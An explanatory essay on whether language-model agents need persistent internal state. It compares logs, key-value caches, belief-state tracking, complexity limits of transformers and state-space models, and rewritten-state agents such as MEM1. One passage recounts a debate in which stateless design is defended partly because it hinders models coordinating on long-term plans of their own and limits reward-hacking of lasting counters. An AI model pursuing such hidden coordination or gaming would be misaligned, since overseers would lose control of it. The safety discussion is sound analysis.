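# Persistent internal state in language models, and whether agency requires a continuously updated world state

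## What counts as state in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. An agent is a system that uses such a model to work through a task in many steps, for instance by searching files, running programs and sending messages. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the system has to carry information forward. Persistent state is information that passes from one step to the next and is updated along the way, as a bank balance is. Most language-model agents today rely instead on something much closer to a record, which only grows longer, like a bank statement.

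### How an agent runs

The harness, the software around the model, carries most of the state from one model call to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead, which may take hundreds of rounds.

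The growing record of messages, actions and tool results is called the log, or transcript. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, unchanged. OpenAI allows the history to be kept on its servers so that a request need only include a reference to it, but Codex doesn't use this option, so that every request is self-contained. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's own coding agent. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness sends everything again. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (2025) that each request grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the total sent over a conversation grows with the square of that number. The log must also fit within the context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time. Before the log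 reaches that limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing the log with a shorter summary from which the work continues.

When the working directory changes during a conversation, the Codex harness appends a message with the new directory to the log and leaves the earlier message with the old directory in place. At every later step, the model has to work out which directory is current. A persistent state would have a single entry for the directory, and the change would overwrite it.

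### Where information can persist

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts agent memory into three forms: tokens, model parameters, and latent memory, which consists of numbers inside the model other than its weights. A finer division into five places is more useful here, because memory of the same form can last much longer in one place than in another.

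| Place | What changes it | How long it lasts | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness appends to it; compaction replaces it | Until compaction, or as long as someone keeps a copy | Mostly |
| Key-value cache | The model adds an entry for each token it processes | Minutes to about a day | No |
| Fixed-size recurrent memory | Each new token rewrites it | As long as the sequence, with older content fading | No |
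| Weights | Training | Until the next round of training | No |
| External files | The agent, a user or any program with access | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Yes |

The "mostly" for the log is there because the user sees only part of the log that the model reads. The log in Codex includes model reasoning in encrypted form, which only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When Codex compacts a conversation, it gets back another encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Ronacher adds that providers insert tokens for tool definitions and formatting, which the user never sees.

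A fixed-size recurrent memory is a grid of numbers whose dimensions stay the same however long the text becomes. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has one. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, for each new token the model first decays the old contents, at a separate rate for each channel, and then adds a correction for that token. Once content has faded, the model cannot retrieve it from the grid. Some researchers want an agent's state to be stored in this kind of memory, or in weights that keep changing during use.

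### The key-value cache

People most often take the key-value cache for a hidden memory. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token by comparing it with the tokens before it. For every token, at every layer, the network computes a key, which later tokens are compared against, and a value, which they take in to the extent that they match the key. The system saves these results so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. According to OpenAI's documentation, the saved cache holds the keys and values, not the tokens themselves. A later request can reuse the cache only if it begins with exactly the same tokens, so a change near the start prevents reuse of everything after it. OpenAI's newer models have a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes or one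 hour, with deletion soon afterwards.

An agent can continue after its cache expires. The harness resends the log and the model recomputes the keys and values, which costs the user some money and delays the reply. This works because the tokens and the weights together determine the cache. The only random step is drawing the next token from the model's probabilities, and the drawn token goes into the log, so the cache contains no record of a choice that is missing from the tokens. The rebuilt cache matches the old one only if the tokens are the same. If the harness drops the model's earlier reasoning from the log, the model computes the new cache from a different text.

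The rebuilt cache differs from the old one by numerical error, which can change the model's output. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 yields 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1. A system that reads a long prompt in one pass adds the same numbers in a different order from one that has built its cache token by token. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three open models on school mathematics problems with and without a cache. The outputs always diverged at some point in 16-bit arithmetic, but the differences in tokens disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

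*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) reports the most direct test. Lorup stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through each of 200 science questions and let it continue twice, once from the live cache and once from a cache rebuilt in one pass from identical tokens. In a 16-bit format, the two continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions, typically after about 88 tokens, and 49 final answers changed. With 32-bit arithmetic on the same tokens, none did. Lorup then exchanged caches between paired runs. In all 67 diverged pairs, across two versions of the model, each run then produced the text that belonged to the cache it had received.

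The cache therefore affects what comes next, and small differences in it matter, but those differences do not seem to amount to extra knowledge. The live caches led to 93 correct answers and the rebuilt ones to 95, a gap well within chance. Chodavarapu and Xu found higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions, which is some evidence that the rounding is biased in one direction, but they cut the outputs off at 128 tokens, which is short for worked mathematics. Even in their experiments, the 32-bit result shows that the divergence comes from arithmetic.

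The effect compounds in agents, because one changed token can alter a tool call and everything the agent sees afterwards. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports on eighty multi-step episodes of tool use. With cache reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it on, a seven-billion-parameter model diverged from the recomputed run in 37.4 percent of episodes at 16-bit precision, and in 82.5 percent when its weights were compressed to about four bits each. On a separate set of single-question mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Resending the text therefore gives a restored agent the same information, but the agent may act differently.

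### Rereading a history and updating a state

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, supplies notation for the contrast between a log and a state. Let *h*(*t*) be the history up to step *t*, that is, all observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in the general case it reads the whole history together with the task *g*:

action(*t*) = π(*h*(*t*), *g*)

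The alternative is to keep a state *z* and revise it whenever something new comes in:

*z*(*t*+1) = *f*(*z*(*t*), observation)

The function *f* is the state update. (Zhu's version also takes in the agent's latest action, which one can count as part of what the agent observed.) The policy then takes *z*(*t*) as input instead of *h*(*t*). An agent of the first kind works out the present situation from the record at every step, while an agent of the second kind works it out once and then only amends it.

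The line between a log and a persistent state is blurry. Hu and colleagues write agent memory as a single evolving quantity and treat logging as its simplest update, in which the update function *f* only appends the new observation. For a persistent state, *f* may also overwrite, merge and discard. A coding agent that compacts its log falls between the two, because it appends for a long stretch and then rewrites everything at once.

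By definition, *z*(*t*) is computed from the history, so a policy that reads the complete history could always compute *z*(*t*) and act on it. A policy that reads only *z*(*t*) can match one that reads the complete history only if *z*(*t*) has kept whatever bears on the decision, a property that Zhu calls control sufficiency. Since the state contains nothing that a complete log lacks, a case for persistent state has to rest on efficiency, on gaps in real logs, or on models being poor at working out the situation from a long text.

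### Belief about a world the agent cannot fully see

This matters mainly because an agent usually can't tell what situation it is in from its latest observation alone, a condition called partial observability. The agent's estimate of how things are now is its world state, which can be as crude as a note reading "parcel not here yet". A belief state is a more exact version that assigns a probability to each situation the agent might be in, given everything observed so far.

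A belief state obeys an update in two steps. The agent first predicts, working out how the situation may have changed since the last step. For each possible present situation *s′* it sums over the earlier situations *s*:

predicted belief in *s′* = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, action) × old belief in *s*

It then corrects the prediction by the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

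new belief in *s′* ∝ P(observation | *s′*) × predicted belief in *s′*

Suppose an agent managing a stockroom is waiting for a parcel and believes there is a 0.5 probability that the supplier has shipped it. A "shipped" message arrives with probability 0.8 if the supplier has shipped the parcel, and with probability 0.1, by mistake, if not. The message arrives. The probability of a shipped parcel and a message is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of an unshipped parcel and a message is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent's belief that the parcel has shipped therefore rises to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89.

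A shipped parcel reaches the shelf by the next day with probability 0.5, so before anyone looks, the 0.89 probability that the parcel has shipped splits evenly between "on its way" and "on the shelf". The agent then looks and finds the shelf empty. If the look is reliable and the supplier shipped nothing overnight, this rules out "on the shelf" and leaves "on its way" four times as likely as "not yet shipped".

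| | Not shipped | On its way | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After the message | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Next day, before looking | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After seeing the empty shelf | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

The agent's probability that the parcel has shipped falls to 0.80. An agent that had lost the message and knew only the original odds and the empty shelf would put it at about 0.33. Both see the same empty shelf, but the right conclusion also depends on the earlier message, which is no longer in view.

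An agent with a log can also reach 0.80 by rereading the message and repeating the calculation, but it has to calculate correctly every time. If the supplier then writes to say that the message was sent by mistake, this agent can cross it out and arrive at one in three. An agent that kept only the figure 0.80, with no record of where it came from, cannot tell how far to lower it.

The example also separates a world model from a world state. A world model is knowledge of how things change, in particular of what follows from each action. Here it consists of the figures 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 for how messages and parcels behave, which stayed the same throughout. These figures are part of the update *f*, which revises the world state *z*, in this case from 0.50 to 0.89 to 0.80. An expert in logistics who has never seen this stockroom has a good world model but doesn't know where the parcel is. The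 literature uses the terms more loosely. Zhu's definition of a world model includes the "structure, state, or dynamics" of an environment, which covers both. The narrower sense is useful because evidence that a language model knows how parcels generally behave is not evidence that it is tracking this one.

### Three senses of consistency

People who want agents to have a persistent state often say that it would keep them consistent, which can mean three different things. The first is consistency with the agent's own earlier commitments, which are choices meant to fix its later behaviour. Suppose the stockroom agent has promised a customer that it will order from a second supplier if the shelf is empty on Wednesday. It is consistent in this sense if it keeps that promise. The second is consistency with past observations. An agent that has heard from a supplier but reports that it hasn't is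 inconsistent in this sense, even if it keeps all its promises.

The remaining sense is consistency with the world as it is now. Five minutes after the agent looked, a colleague may have put the parcel on the shelf. If so, the agent's 0.20 for "not shipped" is out of date, even though it still follows from everything the agent has observed. Keeping a more careful record would not correct it; the agent has to look again. But looking at the shelf again would not tell the agent about the promise to the customer. Coding agents can have the same problem with outdated information. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from a file when a session starts, and Anthropic notes that an edit to the file during the session does not reach the prompt until a restart or a compaction. Until then, the model works from the version the harness read earlier, which no longer matches the file.

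The dispute over persistent state is about whether an agent needs a state *z*(*t*) that it carries forward and revises, and if so, whether that state should be stored in text that people can inspect or in numbers inside the model. Some definitions of agency require such a state, however well an agent performs without it. Under other definitions, whether an agent needs one is an empirical question. A model that works out its situation at each step from the log and new observations may or may not keep its commitments, respect its evidence and stay current as well as one that carries an estimate forward, and the answer may differ among the three.

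## The view that a log and fresh observation are enough

The simplest position in this dispute is that an agent already has everything a persistent state could give it if it keeps a full log, rereads it at each step and checks the world when in doubt. Most current agents roughly work this way, so no new technology would be needed. The position rests on an argument about information that is close to a theorem. It also rests on the more practical claims that models can work out what they need from a log and that systems without hidden state are easier to test and repair.

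### The information argument

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, defines a state as a "sufficient statistic" of a system's history: the current state and the inputs to come settle what the system will do, however it got there. Since one computes *z*(*t*) from *h*(*t*), it cannot contain anything that the complete log lacks. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

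I(future; *z*(*t*)) ≤ I(future; *h*(*t*))

Here I(*a*; *b*) measures how much information *b* gives about *a*. The inequality means that a state gives at most as much information as the log, with equality when the state is sufficient.

In practice, an updated state may do worse than a log, because whoever designs the update has to decide what to discard before knowing what will matter. Suppose the stockroom agent's state records each parcel's location and expected date, and a customer asks whether the supplier ever said the goods were fragile. The supplier said so in a message three weeks ago, but the state has no entry for fragility. An agent with the log can look the message up.

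The argument depends on a complete log and doesn't account for the effort of working out the current state from it. The list of moves in a chess game is enough to determine the current position, but a person who hears the moves read aloud may still not know where the knights are. Even a complete log is therefore enough only if the model can compute what it needs from it.

### Belief states inside transformers

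Some of the best evidence that transformers can recover a belief state from a log comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A transformer trained only on the letters learned to predict the next one.

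Because the researchers knew how the machine worked, they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe after any sequence of letters. Let η be the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and let *T*(*x*) be a table with the probability of each move that emits the letter *x*. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief is

η′ = η*T*(*x*) / (η*T*(*x*)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing *x*. This is the predict-and-correct rule from the stockroom, written in one line.

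With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern with finer and finer detail, which a network would be unlikely to reproduce by accident. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers that the transformer's last layer computes for each letter, and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the true beliefs. The points on this plane reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually over training. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

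The researchers used a second process to test whether the network had learned beliefs or only next-letter predictions that resemble them. This process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next bit, so a network that tracked only the next bit could merge them. The trained network kept them distinct, and distances between its internal representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The distinctions were missing from the last layer and appeared only when the researchers looked at all the layers together.

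So training on prediction alone can produce a network that computes a belief state from its input text, with no separate memory. It is less clear how far this applies to agents. Each of these networks learned a single artificial process with a few hidden states. Their belief states were also about the process that produced the text. For a model trained on human writing, that process is mostly the writer, whereas an agent needs beliefs about its files or its stockroom.

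The formula is also difficult to compute, because the belief after *n* tokens is the starting belief multiplied by *n* of these tables in order, then rescaled. In many noisy processes old observations soon stop mattering, so a network can approximate the belief by attending to recent ones. This is harder when every update continues to affect the belief indefinitely.

### Why one pass may fall short

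Suppose five numbered balls sit in a row and someone repeatedly swaps pairs of them. Each swap is a permutation, a rearrangement of the five places, and the final position of ball 5 depends on the composition of all the swaps in order. With a persistent state, this is easy to track. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so one can remember the current arrangement and update it after each swap, and the thousandth swap is no harder than the first. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, notes that such problems are easy for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them, and hard for anything with a fixed depth of computation.

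A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works only from the results of the layer below. No chain of dependent steps can be longer than the number of layers, however many swaps the prompt describes.

The network could combine the swaps in pairs instead of applying them one at a time. It could combine the first and second into one permutation and the third and fourth into another, then combine those results, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit as swaps are added, while the network has a fixed number of layers.

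Some problems have a shortcut, because attention can pool many tokens in one layer. If people keep flipping a light switch, its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so the network can count flips and ignore their order. Order matters when swapping balls, however. If three balls start in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B.

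A task can depend on order and still have a shortcut. The result of successive rearrangements of three or four objects depends on the order in which they are made, but mathematicians can break the calculation into a few stages that each amount to counting, and a fixed number of layers can in principle handle a fixed number of stages. Groups of permutations that break down in this way are called solvable. No such breakdown exists for five objects, which is why five became the standard test case.

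Complexity theory makes this precise. A transformer that answers in one pass can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of constant depth can compute when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length, including gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Composing permutations of five objects belongs to the class NC¹, where depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹ because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other state-tracking problem in the class can be converted into it. If a one-pass transformer could solve it at every length, the two classes would be equal. Nearly everyone in the field expects that they are different, but nobody has proved it, so the limit depends on that conjecture.

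The limit also concerns sequences of unbounded length. Twenty rounds is not many for a network with dozens of layers, so we need experiments, not the theorem alone, to explain a failure on a few thousand swaps.

### Recurrent models and the same limit

State-space models carry a fixed-size memory from token to token, and many people expected them to do better. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the most common ones, S4 and Mamba, are subject to the same limit. In these models the memory *h* changes by the rule

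*h*(*i*) = *A*(*i*)*h*(*i*−1) + *B*(*i*)*x*(*i*)

where *x*(*i*) is the new input and the matrix *A*(*i*) determines what happens to the old contents. The effect of an early token on the present memory is the product of all the *A* matrices since. In S4 the matrix is the same at every step, so the product is just a power of one matrix. In Mamba it varies but is diagonal, so each entry of the memory is multiplied by its own factor and the entries never mix. Either way, a shallow circuit can compute the memory at step *i* directly, without passing through the steps before it. A recurrence that a shallow circuit can flatten like this is no more powerful than a shallow circuit. One can also see the problem without the theory: to follow a swap, a memory has to move the contents of one slot into another, and a diagonal matrix can only scale each slot where it stands.

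Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on three problems, each with 60 possible states so that none required more memorisation than another. The first was addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. In the second, order matters but the group is solvable. The third used permutations of five objects, restricted to those made from an even number of swaps, which are just as hard as unrestricted permutations. For each sequence length, they recorded the fewest layers a model needed to pass 90 percent accuracy. A plain recurrent network needed only one layer for all three problems at every length. On both problems where order matters, Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

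The result on the second problem matters more in practice, because the theory does not rule out a solution. Either these architectures can do less than the theory allows, or training fails to find the solution. However, S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, likewise found that the two families have different strengths, and that state-space models have exact solutions to some simpler tracking problems that are difficult for transformers.

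There are two known ways around this limitation. One is to apply a non-linear function to the memory at every update, which turns the model into a traditional recurrent network and makes it hard to train in parallel. *M²RNN* (2026) is an attempt to make this practical at scale, with a matrix as the memory. The other is to use an update matrix that depends on the input and mixes the memory's entries. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) proposes matrices that are mostly zeros, to limit the computation needed.

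Gated DeltaNet, a widely studied design, also takes the second route. Apart from a factor for gradual forgetting, it multiplies its memory by I − β*kk*ᵀ, where the direction *k* and the strength β depend on the token. If *k* points at one slot and β is 1, the update clears that slot so that a new value can go in. If *k* points along the difference between two slots that hold *a* and *b*, and β is 2, the update swaps their values by subtracting *a* − *b* from the first slot and adding it to the second. If the designers cap β at 1, the closest this update can get to a swap is averaging the two slots, which loses their separate values. With β allowed up to 2, Gated DeltaNet can in theory track any system with a finite number of states.

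*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests how much of this holds in practice. Its benchmark, StateBench, has long lists of variable assignments at four levels of difficulty. The small models in the table below have 275 million parameters. They were trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested on lists of up to 64,000. The frontier models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They had no special training and had to write out the final values.

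| How a value changes | Example from the stockroom | Small transformers | Small Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | An order number | Fail on longer lists | Correct at all lengths | Strong |
| Overwritten | A parcel's latest location | Fail on longer lists | Correct at all lengths | Strong |
| Changed by an amount | A running stock count | Fail on longer lists | Correct at all lengths | Collapse on long inputs |
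| Exchanged with another value | Two parcels trade shelves | Never fully learn it | Correct to about ten times the training length | Collapse on long inputs |

The frontier models' collapse came somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, which is well within the length of an ordinary agent's log.

Architectures that escape the limit in theory don't necessarily do better in practice. Two seven-billion-parameter models with ordinary pretraining were also tested on the benchmark: Olmo 3, a transformer, and a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers and β up to 2. Both were right about 90 percent of the time on overwritten values but performed at chance on swaps at every length. The hybrid's architecture can handle swaps, but training on ordinary text does not seem to teach the model to do so.

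This result is mixed for the log view. Much of what an agent has to track belongs in the second row, such as the working directory, the status of a ticket, or the last thing a supplier wrote. To get such a value from a log, a model only has to find the latest mention, and frontier models do this well over long texts. The state of a program can be harder to track. The StateBench study took samples from a test of code understanding and counted the steps at which a change to a variable could alter the final output. The samples clustered at both extremes, so some ordinary code depends on nearly every step, as the two hardest levels do. A model is likely to lose track of such code if it only reads it.

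### Writing the steps down

The standard reply is that a model can write down intermediate results. The proofs about transformers apply to models that answer without a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer. Every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. If it writes the arrangement of the balls after each swap, the next pass can start from the latest arrangement and apply one more swap, which takes only a few layers. A thousand swaps then take a thousand written lines and at least a thousand steps in sequence, so the length of the text makes up for the network's limited depth.

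Each of those lines is a world state, which the model computes from the previous one and a new event. The model is therefore updating a state, although defenders of the log can fairly say that it still has no memory except the log. The log differs from a persistent state only in keeping the old values. Its defenders are really defending the claim that engineers don't have to build anything for these updates to happen.

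Writing out the state after each step is slow, because a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Recording five variables after each of 64,000 assignments takes at least 320,000 tokens, added to a log that already took a lot of compute to read. Errors also accumulate. If each written step is right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, a thousand steps in a row are all right about 90 percent of the time, and 64,000 steps about once in 600 attempts. If the harness drops earlier reasoning from the log, the model again has only the list of swaps.

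The StateBench results suggest that these drawbacks matter. The study describes the frontier models as reasoning models, so they could have written out the variables after every assignment. Either they didn't, or they made a mistake while doing so, but we can't tell which from the scores. An agent with tools can do less work by writing a short program that applies the assignments, running it, and reading the result. A benchmark that forbids tools therefore understates what an agent with a log can do, at least when the updates are regular enough for a program to process.

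*[Linkpost] The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, a forum note on the paper by Sarrof and colleagues, suggests that architectures that can do little in a single pass may be more transparent, since they have to do their harder thinking in text. This side benefit interests safety researchers, but it is only available to people who can read the text. In Codex, as described above, the reasoning reaches the log in encrypted form.

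The difficulty of tracking state depends on what the log contains, so the harness can often remove the need for serial work. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking a chess game is hard when each move is written as a starting square and a target square. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may be easier. They also show that one benchmark's stories about objects changing hands are worded in a way that makes the problem easy, and that a slight change in wording would make it hard. Models in the StateBench study also handled a sequence much better in one format than as edits to spreadsheet cells.

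A tool that reports the resulting situation after each action helps even more. Once the agent has seen where the five balls are, it only has to track the swaps made since then. Frequent observation keeps the agent up to date, and it also answers part of the computational objection because it keeps the chain of updates short.

### The engineering case for stateless systems

Engineers also like logs for reasons that have little to do with what a model can compute. Large internet companies build many of their services from stateless parts, which receive everything they need with each request and keep nothing afterwards. Databases store whatever has to last. Interfaces to language models started out the same way. According to the software developer Zechner (2025), the server at first appeared stateless to the user, whose own program kept the log.

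In 2023 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski debated this design online with an anonymous commenter, an engineer who worked on software for running AI models. The commenter thought that engineers had learned to avoid accumulated state because it ruins reliability, even in programs written entirely by people, and that they would and should avoid it in AI too. Engineers can test a frozen model on a wide range of inputs and then put that same model into service. If the model keeps learning on the job, it comes to differ from the version that passed the tests. The commenter pointed to self-driving cars, whose makers train the driving software beforehand and do not let it learn on the road.

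Stateless models are also easy to restart and replace. A long task can be continued by giving a new session the text of the old one. The new session can use a different model, since the text contains everything needed to continue. The commenter saw this as a safety advantage, because it is harder for models to coordinate on a long-term plan of their own if the next session may go to a model with a different training history. The commenter most feared a lasting counter, such as money earned or users satisfied, because a system built to raise it might find ways to do so that nobody had tested.

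The commenter still allowed memory in the form of text. An assistant could receive a user's earlier conversations, provided that people could read the whole record and any other model could load it. The commenter ruled out learning during use and any hidden quantity that changed how the model handled its input. This position is the log view with the added condition that the log be legible.

Demski replied that people would want personal assistants that remember them, so companies would build such assistants. Demski's deeper objection was that core human competencies build on memory, so a system without it would lack much more than recall. Demski therefore hesitated to call a stateless system a general intelligence. Demski did not name these competencies, and admitted that the point was not a compelling answer to the engineering argument, since engineers could choose not to build general intelligence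 in that sense.

Each conceded some points. Demski became about 75 percent convinced, though not 95 percent, that companies would avoid accumulated state more than Demski had expected, and noted that one of Microsoft's first restrictions on its Bing chatbot was a limit on conversation length. Demski also accepted that stateless designs make safety more a matter of testing, but doubted that testing would be enough. Demski then raised a new problem, which came from a conversation with a brother. The Bing chatbot had no memory between sessions, but it could retrieve information about its past by searching the web, where it found reports of its earlier conversations and of the person who had exposed its code name, Sydney.

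The commenter agreed that this kind of state is almost inevitable, and proposed to contain it by dividing the work among several models. One might design a building, a second check the plans and a third run the construction machines, with the second and third cut off from any data that changes. That isolation may work for a model that inspects plans, but not for a coding agent, which has to change files and then read them again. A coding agent constantly writes state into its environment, so it encounters situations that no one tested, even if its weights are frozen.

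Today's agents meet only some of the commenter's conditions. Codex sends self-contained requests to a model with fixed weights, as the commenter wanted, but its encrypted reasoning and compacted history are not legible, and a competitor's model could not load them. Restarting is also less exact than the argument suggests, since Lorup's experiments with rebuilt caches showed that the same text can lead to a different continuation. As for Demski's objection, a log does give an agent memory within a task. But a log is least effective where remembering should make the agent better at something, because the agent benefits from an old lesson only if the lesson is in the text and the model applies it afresh each time.

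### The world as its own memory

The other half of the view, fresh observation, has a longer history in robotics. In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. Many robots of the time built an internal map, used it to plan and then acted, and they failed when the map no longer matched the room. Brooks instead built robots from simple layers that connected sensors to motors, with no central model.

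Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. The layer that found a can and drove up to it sent no signal to the arm. The arm began to reach when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped moving, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Because the robot's own position indicated that a can was in front of it, Herbert did not need to store that fact in a variable that could go out of date.

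The closest equivalent today is a coding agent that rereads a file before changing it. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, a developer's blog post, explains why this is necessary. When an agent reads a file, a copy of the contents enters the log. If the agent, a person or a formatting program later changes the file, the old copy stays in the log. The model then has two or more versions in its input and may work from the wrong one. Test results also go stale, because the long report of failures stays in the log after the agent fixes the bug.

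The post proposes that the harness insert the current contents of chosen files and folders into every request. The model would then see an outside edit at the next step, even if nothing had prompted it to reread the file. Unlike a pure log, this harness replaces the old contents instead of adding to them, and in that respect it works like a persistent state. But an agent with a state *z* computes the new value from the old one and can get it wrong, while this harness copies it from the disk.

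Fresh observation also takes computation and time. If files near the front of the prompt change, the provider can't reuse its cache for anything after them. Each extra observation the agent makes requires another call to the model. The post describes agents that spend their first couple of minutes on a task reading files one by one.

A more basic weakness is that observation reveals only the present state. The files in a project can show that a function is missing, but not that the user deleted it on purpose and asked the agent never to restore it. A test that fails one time in fifty will probably pass when the agent reruns it, but that is poor evidence that the earlier failure didn't matter. If an agent can't tell whether it has sent a payment, and the bank offers no way to check, sending it again risks paying twice.

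In cases like these the agent has to rely on its log, and fresh observation can't replace what the log loses. If compaction drops the user's instruction about the deleted function, the agent can reread the whole project and find nothing wrong with putting the function back. Even a complete log can lack the fact in question, as when a user asks a model to think of a number and not reveal it.

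## The view that the agent should maintain a written state

Supporters of a written state accept that a complete log contains everything, but think a model should not have to reread it all. They propose that the agent act on a short text or data structure that describes the present situation, and revise it whenever something happens. The log is then stored or discarded. In the notation used earlier, the language model performs the update *f* by writing. A model that writes out the arrangement of the balls after each swap already does part of this, but the old arrangements must also be removed from its input.

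### What a growing log costs

Much of an agent's log is raw tool output, such as web pages and test reports that mattered for only one step. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, describe how keeping it all leaves less and less of the context window for new reasoning, and leaves early mistakes and irrelevant search results in context until the end. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, add that the log may grow longer than any the model was trained on.

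Rereading is also expensive. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 3,000 tokens to the log. At step *k* the model reads 3,000 × *k* tokens, so the total is

3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 3,000 × 20,100 = 60.3 million tokens

An agent that reads a 5,000-token state and the latest 3,000 tokens processes 8,000 tokens per step, or 1.6 million in total. That is about 38 times fewer, and the ratio grows with the length of the task.

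Caching narrows the difference in price. At each step the provider can reuse its cache for everything except the newest 3,000 tokens. *Claude API Memory Tool*, a third-party guide, lists cached tokens at a tenth of the base price. At that rate, the 59.7 million reread tokens cost about as much as 6 million new ones. Caching saves little on a state that changes at every step, and the model also has to write that state. The table assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and it omits the cost of writing actions, which is the same for every agent.

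| What the model reads | Tokens read over 200 steps | Cost, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | 60.3 million | 6.6 million |
| A log compacted to 5,000 tokens whenever it passes 150,000 | About 16 million | About 2.2 million |
| A 5,000-token state, rewritten in full at each step | 1.6 million | 6.6 million |
| A 5,000-token state, with 500 tokens of edits at each step | 1.6 million | 2.1 million |

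A written state is therefore cheap only if the model edits it instead of rewriting it, and even then it costs about the same as ordinary compaction. An agent that rereads a long log can lose the cache discount, though, because a cache with a five-minute lifetime may expire during a slow tool call. A long log also takes up more computer memory, even when rereading it is cheap. But the stronger argument for a written state has to be that agents perform better with one.

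### Rewriting the state at every step

In MEM1, the model rewrites its whole state at each turn. It writes a passage that combines what it has learned so far with reasoning about what to do next, then issues a search query or an answer. When the search results arrive, the model reads them with its last passage and query and writes a new passage. The harness then deletes the old passage, query and results, leaving only the original task and the newest material.

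Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to do this by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded correct final answers and gave nothing extra for short or well-organised notes. A model that dropped a fact it needed would get the answer wrong, so it learned what to keep. The deletions complicated the training because the text in view kept changing during a run. The researchers joined each run into one sequence and masked parts of it, so each token depended only on the text in view when the model wrote it.

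Each training task combined two questions that required several searches, and the tests combined up to sixteen. The main comparison was with an untrained model twice MEM1's size that kept its full log. With two questions, MEM1 answered an average of 0.71 correctly and the larger model 0.73. With eight, MEM1 averaged 1.87 and the larger model 1.55, and with sixteen, the averages were 1.97 and 0.57. MEM1's longest prompts on the sixteen-question tasks were about a quarter as long as the larger model's.

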